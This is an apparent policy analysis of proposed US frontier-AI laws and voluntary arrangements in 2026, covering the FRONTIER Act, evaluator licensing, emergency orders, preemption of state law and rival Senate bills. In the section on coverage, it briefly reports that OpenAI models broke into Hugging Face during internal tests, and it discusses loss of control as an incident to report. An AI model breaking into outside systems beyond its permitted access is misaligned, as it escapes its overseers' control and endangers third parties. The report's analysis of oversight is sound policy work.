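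The evaluator would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations and 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The company would still hire its own evaluator, as under the Accord, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence from the industry. The bill would protect evaluators from most lawsuits over a disaster they failed to foresee. This might attract more evaluators but would give them one less reason to be careful.

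According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary but could not block a release itself. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

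If the evaluator thought a risk was serious but not imminent, it could only criticise the company and recommend changes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. The bill was still pending in September, with no known vote since. Unless it is enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

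### Which developers and risks the arrangements reach

CAISI's testing agreements and the Accord together include every main frontier developer, but a new developer is outside them until it agrees to take part. The FRONTIER Act would cover a new developer as soon as it began a large enough training run. However, a laboratory that sold nothing would stay below the Act's $50 million revenue threshold no matter how much it spent, and would avoid the framework and the audit.

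The arrangements cover companies better than they cover risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, where government testers had no reason to look. The Accord's promised controls would apply to training, but nothing in the Accord requires a company to tell the government if those controls fail. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control of a model a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, with a deadline of 72 hours according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, called that week's breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

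### Promises without penalties

On the Senate floor the same day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, responded to Trump's view of the companies. He said the question was whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves instead of maximising their share price, not whether to trust any one executive.

The record so far partly supports each of them, since companies kept many of their 2023 promises but several later weakened their pledges to pause, which were the expensive ones to keep. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Because of that race, penalties matter even for honest companies. A company that delays a model for safety is at a disadvantage if its rivals can ignore the same promise, whereas a law would impose the delay on all of them.

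Two of the companies that signed the Accord do not accept that promises are enough. OpenAI wrote in June that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", in a blueprint for federal law that Khan (2026) reproduces and annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI proposed that the law require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under its proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's staffing.

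Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the same month. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Days later, Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's own models off the market without any such measures.

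Both companies have commercial reasons to want a federal law, since it might replace a growing number of state laws. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's increasingly urgent warnings meeting political intransigence in Washington. Convenience alone would be an odd reason for a company to ask for a power to block its own products, unless it expected its rivals to suffer more.

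### Speed in an emergency

No court or legislature would have moved against Fable 5 as quickly as Lutnick did, but officials can act quickly only when they know that something is wrong. They acted against Fable 5 because Amazon's chief executive happened to mention a jailbreak, and they are not known to have had any warning of the Hugging Face breach.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also doubts that the order could have worked as written. Export controls depend on points where officials can inspect physical goods, and a model sold as a cloud service has none. A foreigner could hide their location, and an American could pass on the model's answers. A source told Axios that an agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have made the controls unnecessary.

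A statute can allow quick action too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger left no time to give it. To stop Fable 5, Lutnick would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and put the facts in writing. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak suggests he would have struggled to support that finding.

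But the bill might not prevent another such letter. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick gave a different reason, that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future secretary could do the same.

### Whether a statute would go out of date

AI changes much faster than Congress legislates, and there is no agreed way yet to measure some of what a law would need to measure. Khan's examples are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. She also warns that definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

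A statute can leave such details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the requirements for frameworks every year and revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. Using these powers would take longer than making a telephone call, because the agency would have to publish draft rules and consider comments. Khan thinks the delay is worthwhile because public consultation makes it harder for the companies with the most expertise to shape the rules in private.

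The bill would still become less effective over time in one respect, because the Under Secretary could raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then in three years developers could match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today with about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an eighth as much. The newest and largest models would remain covered, but a small company could reproduce today's dangerous abilities without coming under the law. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary also lower the threshold.

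Other parts of a law would probably last longer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign and voluntary schemes, finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. These duties do not depend on a particular technology. Obsolescence is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a poor reason to have no statute, particularly as informal standards also date quickly. For example, "Mythos-like" described the frontier in June 2026 but will soon describe ordinary models.

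### What would survive a change of president

Trump's successor could drop the June order, dissolve the Super Intelligence Force and let CAISI's agreements lapse as easily as Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty. Repealing a statute requires a majority in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature.

The Accord might outlast Trump as a habit, if companies found auditors useful or customers came to expect them. The precedent set by the Fable order is more likely to last. R Street warns that such an order is now a standing tool for "this administration or any future one" to use against any company that becomes inconvenient.

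This premise fails the most clearly of the five. The premise about speed is the strongest, although a law could also provide speed. The arrangements could be useful while Congress works on legislation, but they cannot replace a law that needs to last.

### Too weak and too arbitrary

Critics of the arrangements seem to contradict each other. Pascal and Schatz think the arrangements leave companies free to ignore safety, while R Street thinks the Fable order amounted to a mandatory preclearance regime, with "even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". Criticism from both sides might suggest that the administration has found a reasonable middle.

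Both criticisms can be right, because officials have no published standard to apply. Without one, nobody can show that a company in favour broke a rule by releasing a risky model, while a company out of favour can lose a fairly safe model and have no rule to cite in its defence. The arrangements would be weak towards the first company and arbitrary towards the second, and averaging the two would be misleading. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, calls the result "opaque and essentially lawless". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" for the country and the developers.

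The two groups want different remedies. R Street argues for durable, predictable rules mainly because arbitrary ones damage American companies and push other countries to build their own AI. A modest law might satisfy R Street, while Pascal would want one that makes developers pay for harm. Frazier and Rozenshtein find common ground on when to make rules. They expect a serious AI cyberattack eventually, and think the choice is between rules that people can debate now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones afterwards. Rozenshtein was undecided in June about whether frontier models should need a licence, but he thought only Congress could supply proper standards and a defined process.

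| Who | Position on binding federal rules | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Against for now | Trusts the companies and fears losing the lead over China |
| Johnson | Uncommitted | Wants more deliberation and points to the companies' own controls |
| Sacks | Against, and wary of voluntary review | Fears that review will become licensing |
| R Street Institute | For predictable rules, against discretionary orders | Arbitrary orders hurt American industry and invite misuse |
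| Rozenshtein | For a framework set by Congress | Executive policy changes with whoever last spoke to the president |
| OpenAI | For compulsory testing that cannot block a release | Wants one national framework built on state laws |
| Amodei | For a power to block | Some models may be too dangerous to release |
| Schatz | For mandatory standards | Companies will put share prices first |
| Pascal | For liability and regulation | Promises do not stop the race |

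### Whether voluntary arrangements delay a law

A separate complaint is that promises make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, gave this idea an economic form. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which costs time and money. Suppose a law would be worth *L* to the public and the campaign would cost *c*. The public will not bother if voluntary restraint is already worth

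*v* ≥ *L* − *c*.

If a law is worth 10 units to its supporters and campaigning for it costs them 4, companies can prevent the law by offering them 6. When campaigning becomes easier, companies have to offer more. The economists found evidence of this in the United States, where releases of toxic chemicals fell more in places where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was therefore greater.

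The companies signed the Accord when voters were worried and an election was near, which fits the model. But the model also implies that forestalling a law can benefit both sides under some conditions, because the public gets most of what it wanted and everyone avoids a political fight.

Those conditions look doubtful here. In the model, companies restrain themselves before the public decides whether to campaign, and the public can see what it is getting. The Accord's signatories made promises with first deadlines three months away and did not agree to publish the auditors' findings. If the public overestimates *v*, it may give up a law for much less than the model assumes.

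The events of 29 September offer some support for the complaint. After the White House lunch, Johnson spoke about the companies' principles instead of describing a bill. Earlier that month, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* had reported that some House Democrats wanted him to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that pose an imminent threat to national security.

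Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The attempt is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone, because the procedure is meant for uncontroversial business and the bill did not yet have a number.

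Cruz did not rely on the Accord to justify blocking the bill. He said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His worry about Commerce is reasonable after the Fable order, but blocking the bill left Lutnick with the discretion he had used in June and no new standard to limit it.

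Cruz's talks with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on his own bill had also stalled before the lunch, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported early that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that his committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session after the election. To concentrate on child safety, he had already cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess.

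The Accord therefore cannot have caused the impasse, though it may have made it easier for leaders to leave the impasse unresolved. Earlier pledges did not stop the Biden administration from imposing its reporting duty three months later. If the Accord worked, it could even contribute to a later law by showing legislators which audits are practical.

### The attempt to displace state law

The administration has held back state legislation more than the Accord has held back Congress. CSIS traces the effort to 2025, when Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The AI Action Plan told agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. Trump's December 2025 order, which set up the litigation task force, also outlined further funding limits. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress for a light national law that would override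 state laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade judges that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and a statutory conflict is harder to argue while no federal statute on frontier AI exists. Anyone who wants to get rid of SB 53 therefore has a reason to want Congress to act.

While Congress does not act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force, and CSIS says the Illinois law requires independent evaluation. A weak federal law that displaced all three could protect the public less than having no federal law.

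Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on the subjects it regulates. States could not impose new duties on frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws.

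The trade could favour safety, because the FRONTIER Act would give California the compulsory audits that its legislators dropped and would allow penalties of $1 million for each day of a violation. But Khan warns, about OpenAI's similar proposal, that Congress might override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk, because it would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If state law gave way on the day of enactment, the public might have no enforceable framework in the meantime. A clause keeping state duties in force until the federal ones began would close that gap.

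### Rival bills and the new Congress

Several members of Congress had proposals for regulating AI, but none had a timetable. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Hawley wants mandatory national-security testing before release. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports Kennedy's bill and Bernie Sanders's wish to ban superintelligence.

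The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one important way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and nobody had published a text.

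In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement would give developers the protection from favouritism that Amodei had asked for in June, but it would make the blocking power he had also asked for harder to use. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

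| Proposal | Examination | Who could stop a release | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Continuing, by a licensed private evaluator | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
| Warner's bill | By a federal board with at least 45 days' access | The board would set enforceable standards; no separate blocking power reported | Blocked on 29 September |
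| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Disputed | The government, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled, no published text |
| Anthropic's draft | By evaluators who need no licence | The government, after proving its case in court | Under revision |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship and much of his influence over which AI bills advance. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, had described industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress even after the White House lunch.

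Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Some Republicans, such as Hawley, might be willing, and in May Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures close to Trump's movement urged the president to make testing compulsory. The obvious concession for Democrats to offer is pre-emption of state laws, because Trump and Cruz both want it and only Congress can give them a national rule. Democrats would then have to decide how strong a federal law must be to justify giving up existing state laws.
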